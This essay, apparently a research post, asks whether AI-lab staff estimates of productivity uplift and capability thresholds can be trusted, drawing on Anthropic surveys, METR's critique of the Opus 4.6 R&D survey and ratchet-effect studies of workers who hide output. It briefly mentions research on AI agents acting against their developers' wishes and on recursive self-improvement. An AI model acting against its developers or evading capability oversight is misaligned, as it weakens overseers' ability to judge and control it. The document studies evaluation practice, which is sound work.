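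The sample is a bigger weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, while METR staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. People who used AI more also reported larger gains. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

### Fourfold output and eightfold code at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

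That last condition is meant to exclude work that people do only because AI has made it easy. The main productivity question in Anthropic's August 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* had no such condition. It offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time," which count extra work whether or not it is worth much. Anthropic found that 27% of the work employees did with Claude's help consisted of tasks they would not have done otherwise.

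Anthropic itself expected the true uplift in March to be "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and it cited METR's research on overestimation. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their speed in the same proportion as the open-source developers had, the true figure would be about 2.7x. But the same correction may not apply to different people using much better tools a year later.

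Alongside the poll, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, though it says output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. The figure comes from company records, not employees' opinions, but the company calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one obvious reason to pad them.

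More code can also create more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers outside Anthropic. Their individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains.

Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic released this account while preparing to go public and urging an industrywide pause in AI development. A large figure helps with both. But Anthropic also said its two headline numbers were probably too high, which a company that only wanted to impress readers would not do.

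### What would a real 4x imply?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, didn't believe the 4x figure if it meant that Anthropic's staff were in effect working four times as fast at everything. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated this speedup, called serial labor acceleration, at about 1.55x, with low confidence, and guessed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. Greenblatt objected less to the employees' answers than to how little Anthropic had disclosed about details such as the wording of the question and how long people had spent on it. Anthropic later described the method in more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

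To see how much faster AI progress would go, Greenblatt used a simple formula in which research needs both labor and computing power. If the labor speeds up by a factor *L* and the computing power for experiments stays the same, research on better algorithms speeds up by *L* to the power of 0.55. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. This gives

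AI R&D acceleration = (2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

A serial labor acceleration of 4x then makes AI progress about 1.75x as fast, and doubling the pace takes about 5.3x. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The results for AI R&D acceleration vary a lot over that range:

| Serial labor acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
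| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 2.5x | 1.21x | 1.44x | 1.60x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |

A true 4x uplift would therefore either fall well short of Anthropic's factor-of-2 test or just pass it, depending on a number that no employee reports. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one its staff reported, or roughly 40x. With the exponent at 0.55, Greenblatt's formula converts a 40x uplift into more than 5x the pace of progress, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only up to about 30x. Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic might be using a private model of how uplift affects progress, and asked the company to publish it or have outsiders review it. The difference between needing a 5x uplift and needing a 40x uplift is much larger than any plausible exaggeration by an employee.

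Thomas Kwa of METR started from the eightfold rise in code and reached a higher estimate than Greenblatt's. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. That is more than the 2x ceiling in the earlier bottleneck formula, because in this one researchers can partly substitute code for other work, for instance by running several experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa found that making this substitution somewhat easier or harder barely changed the result.

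The weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line written before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they used AI. People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa allowed for these effects and still thought that AI coding agents had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than 2x as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. A METR colleague suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Dividing eight by 1.5 and again by 2 gives about 2.7. The square root of that is about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

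Kwa and Greenblatt both tried to estimate the same kind of uplift, and neither works for Anthropic. Their disagreement shows how far apart informed people can be even when they have no employer's shares to influence them. Neither estimate is comparable with METR's later figure of about 2x for Anthropic, because that figure describes how fast models improve.

### How could anyone recognize self-interest?

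A high estimate is not enough to show self-interest, even when it is proven wrong, as the case of the open-source developers shows. A better test would be to ask people with different stakes the same question, compare their answers with a measurement, and see whether they err in the direction that serves their interests.

Suppose a company timed its researchers' work as METR did, and found a speed uplift of 1.5x both for employees with a lot of stock and for contractors who own none but do similar work. If the contractors estimated 1.9x and the employees 2.2x, the 0.4 error they share would need no financial explanation, but the employees' additional 0.3 might come from the stock. The company could then ask both groups whether the model could replace them within a year, and wait to find out. People who are bad at judging AI would probably overrate it on both questions. If employees overrated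 the model's usefulness but underrated its ability to take their jobs, self-interest would be a much more likely reason.

No AI company appears to have published such a comparison. The closest is a set of interviews in which researchers at AI companies and universities discussed the same future.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Most of those working at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through step-by-step improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Researchers who had left leading AI companies were divided.

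This split fits the theory that equity and company loyalty make people optimistic about AI. Some of the skeptical participants made that argument themselves, saying that AI companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate. But fear for one's job would produce the opposite split. The people whose work AI companies are trying hardest to automate saw the clearest path to automating it, so if they wanted to protect their jobs by playing down the technology, that motive was too weak to show.

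The academics had incentives of their own. One participant thought university researchers could lose funding for talking about runaway AI progress, and another said they risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot." A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. So the academics' answers aren't an unbiased standard for judging the lab researchers' answers.

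Lab researchers may also have known more. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had watched AI improve for years and had seen earlier predictions of an imminent slowdown turn out wrong. Anthropic's own figures for 2026 show its models completing a fast-growing share of the research work. This has so far supported the lab researchers' view, but it doesn't prove that the remaining obstacles will be overcome.

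Selection could also explain lab researchers' optimism. Participants said that "deep believers" in AI often leave universities for the labs. If so, they were optimistic before they owned shares. Former lab researchers could in principle help to separate these explanations, since they have had inside knowledge but no longer have the job. But the interviews included only four, who may have left because of their doubts and may still own stock, so their answers can't separate the explanations.

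The study was small, and its sample was not random. The researchers invited 182 people to get 25 interviews, and found some of them through personal contacts. They used Claude, an Anthropic model, to sort participants' views into the categories behind the lab–academic comparison. Most importantly, the participants were forecasting, so their answers could not be checked in 2025. The interviews show that people with different stakes disagreed, but not that they erred in the direction of their interests.

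### When will AI replace AI researchers?

An older survey suggests the opposite. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do various jobs. The respondents expected AI to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons before it replaced AI researchers, whose work they thought it would be unable to do for many decades.

The respondents are unlikely to have put AI research last to protect their salaries, since most of them would have retired by the forecast date. Pride and familiarity are more plausible reasons, because people know all the awkward parts of their own job and can easily imagine that a surgeon's is simpler. Surgeons might well have put surgery last. They might also have agreed that AI research would be harder to automate, in which case self-interest wouldn't be needed to explain the respondents' ranking. The survey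 has no answers from people in other jobs, so we can't use it to distinguish between these possibilities.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. Respondents asked when machines would outperform humans at every task gave a 50% chance of it happening within 45 years. A separate group, asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, gave a 50% chance of it happening within about 120 years. A machine that does every task better should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close together. If asking about jobs instead of tasks can add 75 years to a forecast, a late date for automating AI researchers' work could be partly a result of asking about it as an occupation.

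### Novelty and the choice of tasks

Staff may also overrate a new model because it is new. After employees began using Mythos Preview, several claimed that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had given it. This is good evidence that first impressions can be too generous, but Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it would have missed contributions that staff had underrated. Its lower assessments also supported its conclusion that the model had not crossed the company's threshold, which gives outsiders a reason to want the details that Anthropic mostly kept private.

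Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because the developers in the 2025 trial were almost as optimistic after the work as before it. Becker and colleagues also saw no clear improvement in results over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time, though the trial didn't establish this.

Researchers can report a large speedup without misjudging anything if they count tasks that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, because no one would have spent four years on it. The fixes may have been very useful,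 but they could still be worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. An engineer who counted the four years when estimating the speedup could honestly report a huge uplift, even if they owned no shares in the company.

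## What happened when a staff survey helped decide whether a threshold had been crossed?

An engineer who overestimates Claude's help in a general poll affects little beyond a published average. The opinions of 16 Anthropic employees had greater consequences in February 2026. The company's automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on those opinions to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic published part of the result and gave METR the questions, which METR examined in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

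### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic asked employees how likely Opus 4.6 was to become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher (an L4 at the company) within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run code, keep notes and carry on with long tasks. Allowing three months was sensible because engineers often find better ways to use a model after its release, so a model could cross the threshold without any new training.

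The question was also hard to answer because respondents had to picture tools that nobody had built yet, guess how well the model would do with them, and compare the result with a whole job. METR doubted that employees could do this reliably, because the developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them. It was especially skeptical that people could estimate the limits of a model they had not used much.

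Eleven employees chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." The other five gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic sent direct messages to only those five to ask what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic disclosed the five answers and the follow-up in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. In its February risk report, it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

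That was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." Even if so, the person had not answered no to the question in the survey. METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that, after the follow-up, the other fifteen had put the chance below 50%.

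METR called the miscount a significant issue in its original review. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without that complaint, but it recommended that readers use the original.

### How "less than 50%" became "far from"

METR also objected to the lowest option on the survey, which covered every probability from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have ticked "Unlikely," and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The published result would have been the same if they had all put the chance at 1%, even though a company should react very differently to those two opinions.

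The wording grew stronger between the questionnaire and the summary that most readers would see:

| Where the wording appears | What it says about Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Lowest option in the survey | Less than a 50% chance of replacing an L4 within three months |
| Survey result in the risk report | No participant believed the model met the threshold |
| Main argument of the risk report | "Not at (or very close to)" full automation of R&D |
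| Executive summary of the risk report | "Far from" full automation of R&D |

An employee who put the chance at 40% could honestly have chosen the lowest option, but probably would not have described the model as "far from" the threshold. Anthropic judged the overall risk from automated R&D to be "very low." The survey alone could not support such strong wording, but Anthropic's other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, may have justified it.

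A smaller change had a similar effect. The employees had judged what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding, but Anthropic left out the qualifier "modest" in the risk report. Readers could therefore think the employees had ruled out more than they had.

### Title, table and follow-up

Anthropic called the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey," referring to AI Safety Level 4, the next level of safeguards in its policy. The company told employees in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. METR didn't think mentioning the purpose was inappropriate, but found it plausible that the title and opening line made employees somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule the level out.

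The key question appeared in a table of capabilities that a replacement L4 would have but "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this label might lead employees to understate what the model could do. It could affect even people who had nothing to gain from either answer, because it showed them what their colleagues expected. The title is more relevant to self-interest because it reminded employees that a high answer could mean extra work or delay for their employer.

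METR rated both of these as minor issues, meaning they were very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. It gave the more serious rating, "significant," to the wide range covered by the lowest option and to doubts about employees' ability to judge such questions. It rated no issue critical.

METR also rated the small sample a minor issue. If Anthropic had picked the 16 staff at random, five high answers would be compatible with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of similar staff answering that way. Even if none of the 16 had given a high answer, about a fifth of similar staff could still have done so.

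METR thought the follow-up could bias the result because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. But contacting only the people who gave one answer can distort the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 12 of 16 employees think replacement is unlikely and 4 think it is likely, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Three people then say "likely" by mistake and one says "unlikely" by mistake, so the first count shows six people saying "likely." The company contacts those six, and the three who misread the question correct themselves. The final count is three instead of four because nobody contacted the person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake.

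These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's eleven may not have included such a person. Contacting all 16 employees would have shown whether they did.

### Did anyone answer dishonestly?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but thought the case for its safety looked flimsy. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that only 11 of the 16 survey respondents had given a strong signal at first, and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. This describes the conditions fairly but doesn't show that pressure changed anyone's answer.

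From what Anthropic told it about the five conversations, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard for answers that implied lower risk. METR had seen only summaries, so this is weak evidence in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a question with so many conditions is easy to misread.

The first round of answers is better evidence that employees felt able to disagree. They knew the survey's purpose, and the people running it could evidently identify them, since they messaged some respondents. Five of the 16 still gave an answer that was inconvenient for the company. We can't tell whether any of the other eleven held back. But a person who changes their answer after discussing the definition may have been sincere both times, and nobody has produced evidence that any of the 16 said something they didn't believe.

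Bias among the people who designed and summarized the survey is harder to dismiss. The title, the table, the wide lowest option, the one-sided follow-up, the miscounted answer and the missing "modest" all made the model look less capable or the result more certain. Independent mistakes would more often have had mixed effects. Motivated reasoning could explain the pattern, but so could a sincere belief that the model can't replace a researcher. A team with that belief may word its questions accordingly and look more closely only at the answers that surprise it. Anthropic also gave METR the details that exposed the miscount, which someone trying to deceive the public would have had good reason to withhold.

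### Right about the risk

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Information that Anthropic shared privately also lowered METR's estimate of the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

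Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. It included months of uneventful public use, which no company has before releasing a model, so Anthropic had to depend more on its staff in February than METR did in April. METR began its official review on March 6 and completed both versions on April 27. By then Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover. An outside review this slow can show whether a company's method was sound, but it comes too late to correct the decision.

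METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument, which even a perfect survey would not have filled. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other dangerous fields, which METR thought was probably right but wanted argued explicitly. Asking whether a model can replace a junior researcher also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up progress. If models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, AI progress could become much faster, and just as dangerous as if models had replaced everyone.

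### Who deserves the credit for a better model?

To judge acceleration, a company also has to decide what caused it. When Mythos Preview was a large jump in capability, Anthropic had to establish whether earlier AI models were responsible. It interviewed the researchers behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had worked without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details of the advances were sensitive.

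Researchers have a personal interest in such an interview, since any credit they give the model could reduce their own. Still, people are probably more reliable about how they made a particular discovery than about what a model might do in three months with better tools. They can recall who had the idea and which code the model wrote, and a company can check their account against its records. Their account was also plausible because the models available at the time were from an earlier, weaker generation. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail, but the public has only its summary of the interviews.

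If OpenAI surveyed its staff about its "High" level, it would also have to choose the respondents, the answer options and a rule for following up on surprising answers. A survey about Google DeepMind's automation level, which concerns all the work of a team, would raise the same difficulty as the L4 question.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It did not cover staff estimates of automation. Outsiders can list the faults in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic shared the questions, so those faults are not evidence that its rivals question their staff any better.

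### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, which covered the period up to July 15, Anthropic used leading indicators, which move before results show up in finished models, to judge how much AI was accelerating progress. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

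METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In the policy's example, where doubling the pace means a gain of 81x in a year, the gain at a factor of 1.97 would be about 76x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public wording was too broad in the same way as the lowest option in the February survey. "Less than a factor of 2" covers both 1.1 and 1.97, just as "less than 50%" covers both 1% and 49%. Each range ended at the point where a higher answer would have had consequences, so readers couldn't tell how close the company was to that point.

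Anthropic's statement was still an honest summary of its central estimate. The real figures are private, but suppose its best guess was 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Anthropic would then have thought the true factor was probably below 2, with a 37% chance that it was higher. The public report also contained some warnings. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before, and Zinner quotes a passage in which the company called its AI models a key factor in the faster progress continuing up to July 15.

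The public report left out that Anthropic found it plausible that the factor was already above 2. Confidentiality seems a weak reason for the omission, because competitors would have learned little more from "close to 2" than from "less than 2." The public wording made a borderline result look more reassuring than it was, but it doesn't show that an employee gave a false estimate, since the less reassuring wording was in the company's own private report.

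METR described the threshold as an early warning, meant to come before the danger, so it could think that the July models had plausibly crossed it and also agree that they posed little catastrophic risk. If a company treats crossing the threshold as an admission that its models are dangerous, it has more reason to avoid reporting that they crossed it, and the warning becomes much less useful.

METR published its criticism of the August wording on November 5, almost four months after July 15. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of the August report. METR reviewed the relevant section as part of its study of acceleration at Anthropic.

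In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5x or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. The two estimates may rest on different measures, so they don't show that the speedup changed between August and September. But "at least 1.5x" emphasizes how much faster progress has become, while "less than 2x" emphasizes that it hasn't reached the threshold.

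### How much did staff opinion count by the fall?

Staff judgment had become a smaller part of the published evidence since February. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's September release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of the team that tracks AI R&D, but it also ran a few tests of its own. This evidence was much broader than 16 survey answers.

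In October, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls, using emoji reactions, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the company's faster progress was due to AI.

Cotra nevertheless found that the 12x figure fitted a rough calculation of the labor speedup needed to double the pace of AI progress. Like Greenblatt's formula, the calculation combines labor with computing power, here with equal weight, so speeding up research on algorithms by some factor requires multiplying labor by the square of that factor. Cotra estimated that this research would have to go about two to three times faster, which requires a labor speedup of roughly 4x to 9x. Each further advance also takes more work than the last, which raises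 the estimate to around 10x after several months of faster progress.

Cotra called the estimate very uncertain and said substantially higher or lower figures were plausible, so the match does little to confirm the poll. If staff were overestimating by half, as the developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the true figure would be 8x, which would fit the calculation equally well.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

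Anthropic changed its public position over about two weeks in the filings for its share sale. In the first version, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 amendment, it announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, who compared the three versions, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

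Anthropic may have become more forthcoming partly because a company that sells shares can be liable to investors if its filing misleads them about important risks. METR's findings also came out between the second and third versions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he wrote that AI was accelerating the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine.

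Anthropic based its decision on expected progress rather than on what it had observed from current models, as its policy allows. It said in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, which show a faster trend only after the research behind it is finished.

The November decision therefore avoided the February survey's main weakness, which was that employees had to show that a particular model was already close to replacing a colleague. It also replaced a judgment that researchers could partly check at work with a forecast about models that most outsiders cannot see. METR had seen forecasts of a future model's results but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications of having met the threshold, and would report further.

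## Do workers hide technology or know-how that could replace them?

Nobody has shown that an AI researcher understated what a model can do in order to protect a job. But factory workers have been hiding how fast they can work since at least the 1890s, and economists have reproduced the behavior in experiments. Workers have also hidden what a new tool can do, which is closer to understating an AI model's abilities in a staff survey.

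### Slow work for the stopwatch

A worker on piece rates earns a fixed sum for each item. Factories often set the rate by timing the job, so a worker who knew a quick method had good reason to use a slow one while being timed. Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, documented such behavior among workers who had no union to organize it. Donald Roy, a sociologist who studied a machine shop by working in it, published a similar account in 1952. He found several kinds of restriction, including a limit on output that the whole group kept to day after day. Workers in such shops hid how fast they could work, and sometimes hid better methods they had discovered.

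Workers held back output because they expected to lose by working faster. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) quotes a 1980 history by Clawson: "employers always cut the price they paid workers." A promise not to cut the rate gave little protection, because the employer could put new workers on the job at a lower rate, move the old ones to different work, or reclassify the job. Some workers therefore pressured colleagues who produced too much.

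These accounts leave the size of the loss uncertain, because a manager or visiting researcher can count a worker's output but can't observe how much more the worker could have produced.

### When does hiding pay?

A two-period example shows the ratchet effect. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day by making 100 pieces at $1 each, then finds a trick for making 130. If the worker uses the trick openly in the first period, pay rises by $30 to $130 a day. The employer notices and cuts the rate to about 77 cents for the second period, so 130 pieces earn $100 and the worker no longer gains anything from the trick.

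The worker could instead keep making 100 pieces a day in the first period and finish in just over six hours rather than eight. The employer sees nothing unusual and leaves the rate alone. In the second period, which is the last, the worker can safely make 130 pieces and earn the extra $30 because there is no later cut to fear. If the easier day is worth $20 to the worker, hiding the trick costs $10 a day in the first period and brings in $30 a day in the second.

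Let *g* be the gain from using the trick openly at the old rate and *h* the gain from using it in secret. Let *q* be the chance that the employer cuts the rate after seeing the trick, and *d* the weight of the second period compared with the first. Hiding pays if

*d* × *q* × *g* > *g* − *h*

The left side is the expected loss from a rate cut, and the right side is what the worker gives up by waiting. If the two periods count equally, the worker in the example does better by hiding the trick whenever the chance of a cut is above one in three. Someone about to retire has little reason to hide it. Someone early in a career has a long second period, so *d* can be well above 1 and even a small chance of a cut can make hiding worthwhile.

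An employer could try to lower *q* by promising to leave the rate alone, but workers have to believe the promise. Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, analyzed a firm that can observe neither how hard the job is nor how hard the worker is trying. He found that if neither side can commit to future behavior, no pay scheme will stop the worker from holding back. Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, concluded that in a competitive environment workers will inevitably restrict output and keep good ideas to themselves. They also found that some firms shielded from competition could win their workers' cooperation, citing nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric.

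*When Piece Rates Work* describes how cotton firms in Lancashire made a believable promise to their workers. The two sides negotiated lists of standard rates that gave workers a share of the gains from new techniques, and community standards enforced the lists. Under this arrangement, firms did not cut their rates and workers did not hold back.

Competition between employers for workers can also weaken the ratchet effect, because a worker whose pay is cut can leave. In experiments by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011), competition almost eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favored firms or workers. Macleod and Kenemoto explain why in theory in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*. If other firms want experienced workers, a worker no longer gains by hiding ability, because those firms will pay more for someone who turns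 out to be unusually good. But the problem that Gibbons identified remains when the firm can't see how difficult the job is, because other firms will also pay everyone less for a job that turns out to be unusually easy.

### Holding back alone and in groups

Cardella and Depew measured how much people hold back by paying participants at Texas Tech University piece rates for a real task over two periods. Some participants kept the same rate throughout and had no reason to slow down, so their output served as a baseline for what participants could produce. Others knew that their rate would fall in the second period if they produced too much in the first. When the rate depended on each person's own output, participants held back significantly. They also produced less later on, probably because they had practiced less.

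When the rate depended on the output of a whole group, the effect almost disappeared. Each participant could earn more by working at full speed and leaving it to the others to slow down. But when groups could talk before starting, they held back again.

Not every experiment finds a ratchet effect. Cardella and Depew describe an early experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants revealed their ability in the first period without seeming to think ahead. But they also describe a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period if low output could earn them a higher rate afterward.

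A staff survey resembles the group condition because one answer barely changes the average, but colleagues at an AI company can talk to each other. In Anthropic's October polls, staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack, which others in the channel can normally see. Seeing each other's answers could help a group settle on a convenient figure, high or low, if its members wanted one.

### A better die in Sialkot

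The clearest example of workers misreporting a tool's value comes from Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories make about 30 million soccer balls a year. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which the researchers offered firms there a better way to cut the panels. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather by positioning a metal die by hand and pushing it through with a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together without gaps, but pentagons don't, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24% of each sheet they cut into pentagons. The researchers designed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly and raised the yield from about 250 per sheet to at least 272.

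The new die cut a firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins were around 8%. The typical firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days. In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, $300 in cash to 18 others, and nothing to another 79. They expected the 35 to adopt it quickly and planned to study how the rest copied them. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with the die, as had one firm that received nothing.

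The cutters had a reason to dislike the new die. More than 90% of firms paid piece rates, and the die took more care to position. In later tests, cutters averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Unless the owner raised the rate, the firm would keep the savings on material while the cutter earned less per hour. When the researchers asked firms why they had not adopted the die, 10 of the 18 that replied said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. The one adopter that had received nothing from the researchers was among the largest firms in the city. It paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus and had ordered 32 of the dies by August 2013.

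At one firm, the owner told the researchers' field team that the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. The team then timed the cutter, who told them privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter answered "only 2 to 4 extra panels." The owner asked for a demonstration, and the cutter produced 275 pentagons in 2 minutes 25 seconds. The firm later adopted the die. The cutter's conflicting answers are far stronger evidence of dishonesty than anyone has produced about a staff survey at an AI company.

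### What a month's pay changed

In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the free-die group that were still in business. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner. At each of these firms, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. They included printers because the new pattern also required a small change in their work.

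In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted the die. Eight of the 13 in the payment group accepted the offer, and five adopted the die within six months. None of the 13 in the other group adopted it in that time, though one did within a year. At one firm that turned the offer down, the cutter had told the team that the money was "not worth all the tensions in future."

Because the numbers are small, the researchers calculated the difference they would have found under every possible random assignment of the firms. None would have produced a larger effect over the first six months. The result is somewhat weaker under a stricter definition of adoption, which counts four new adopters instead of five.

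The payment probably didn't work simply as a discount. The typical firm stood to save $413 a month, so an owner who believed in the die would have had little need for a one-time $270 payment to the staff. But owners in the payment group were also told about the conflict of interest, and that warning may have led them to stop trusting what their cutters said about the die. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the money.

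### Why owners listened to their cutters

The owners could have guessed that their cutters had something to lose, but Atkin and colleagues explain why it could still make sense to listen to them. In their model, a new die may be useless, it may be faster, or it may save material but slow the cutter down. A cutter on piece rates will honestly recommend the fast die and reject the useless one, because he and the owner want the same thing in both cases. He will also reject the slow die that saves material. An owner who follows his advice will miss that die, but will get the fast ones and avoid useless purchases. If slow, money-saving dies are rare, this is better than ignoring the cutter.

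The owners' behavior roughly fits the model. Ten of 22 said they had consulted their head cutter. All three whose cutters recommended the die adopted it, while four of the six whose cutters advised against it did not.

Managers at an AI company may be in a similar position. Their researchers can judge most tools reliably and still give misleading answers about the one that could replace them, and managers would not detect this from the researchers' good record on other tools.

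The owners could also have offered a higher rate for work with the new die. When the researchers asked why they hadn't, the most common answer was that workers would then expect extra pay for other things. Other owners thought workers would find it unfair, or said the idea had not occurred to them. Most cutters said it wasn't their place to suggest a change.

### The die did not replace the cutters

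The new die saved material but slowed the cutters down, at least at first. It did not replace them, and Atkin and colleagues expected it to increase demand for skilled cutters slightly. The experiment is good evidence that workers misinform employers about a tool that lowers their pay, but it is not direct evidence about tools that take their jobs.

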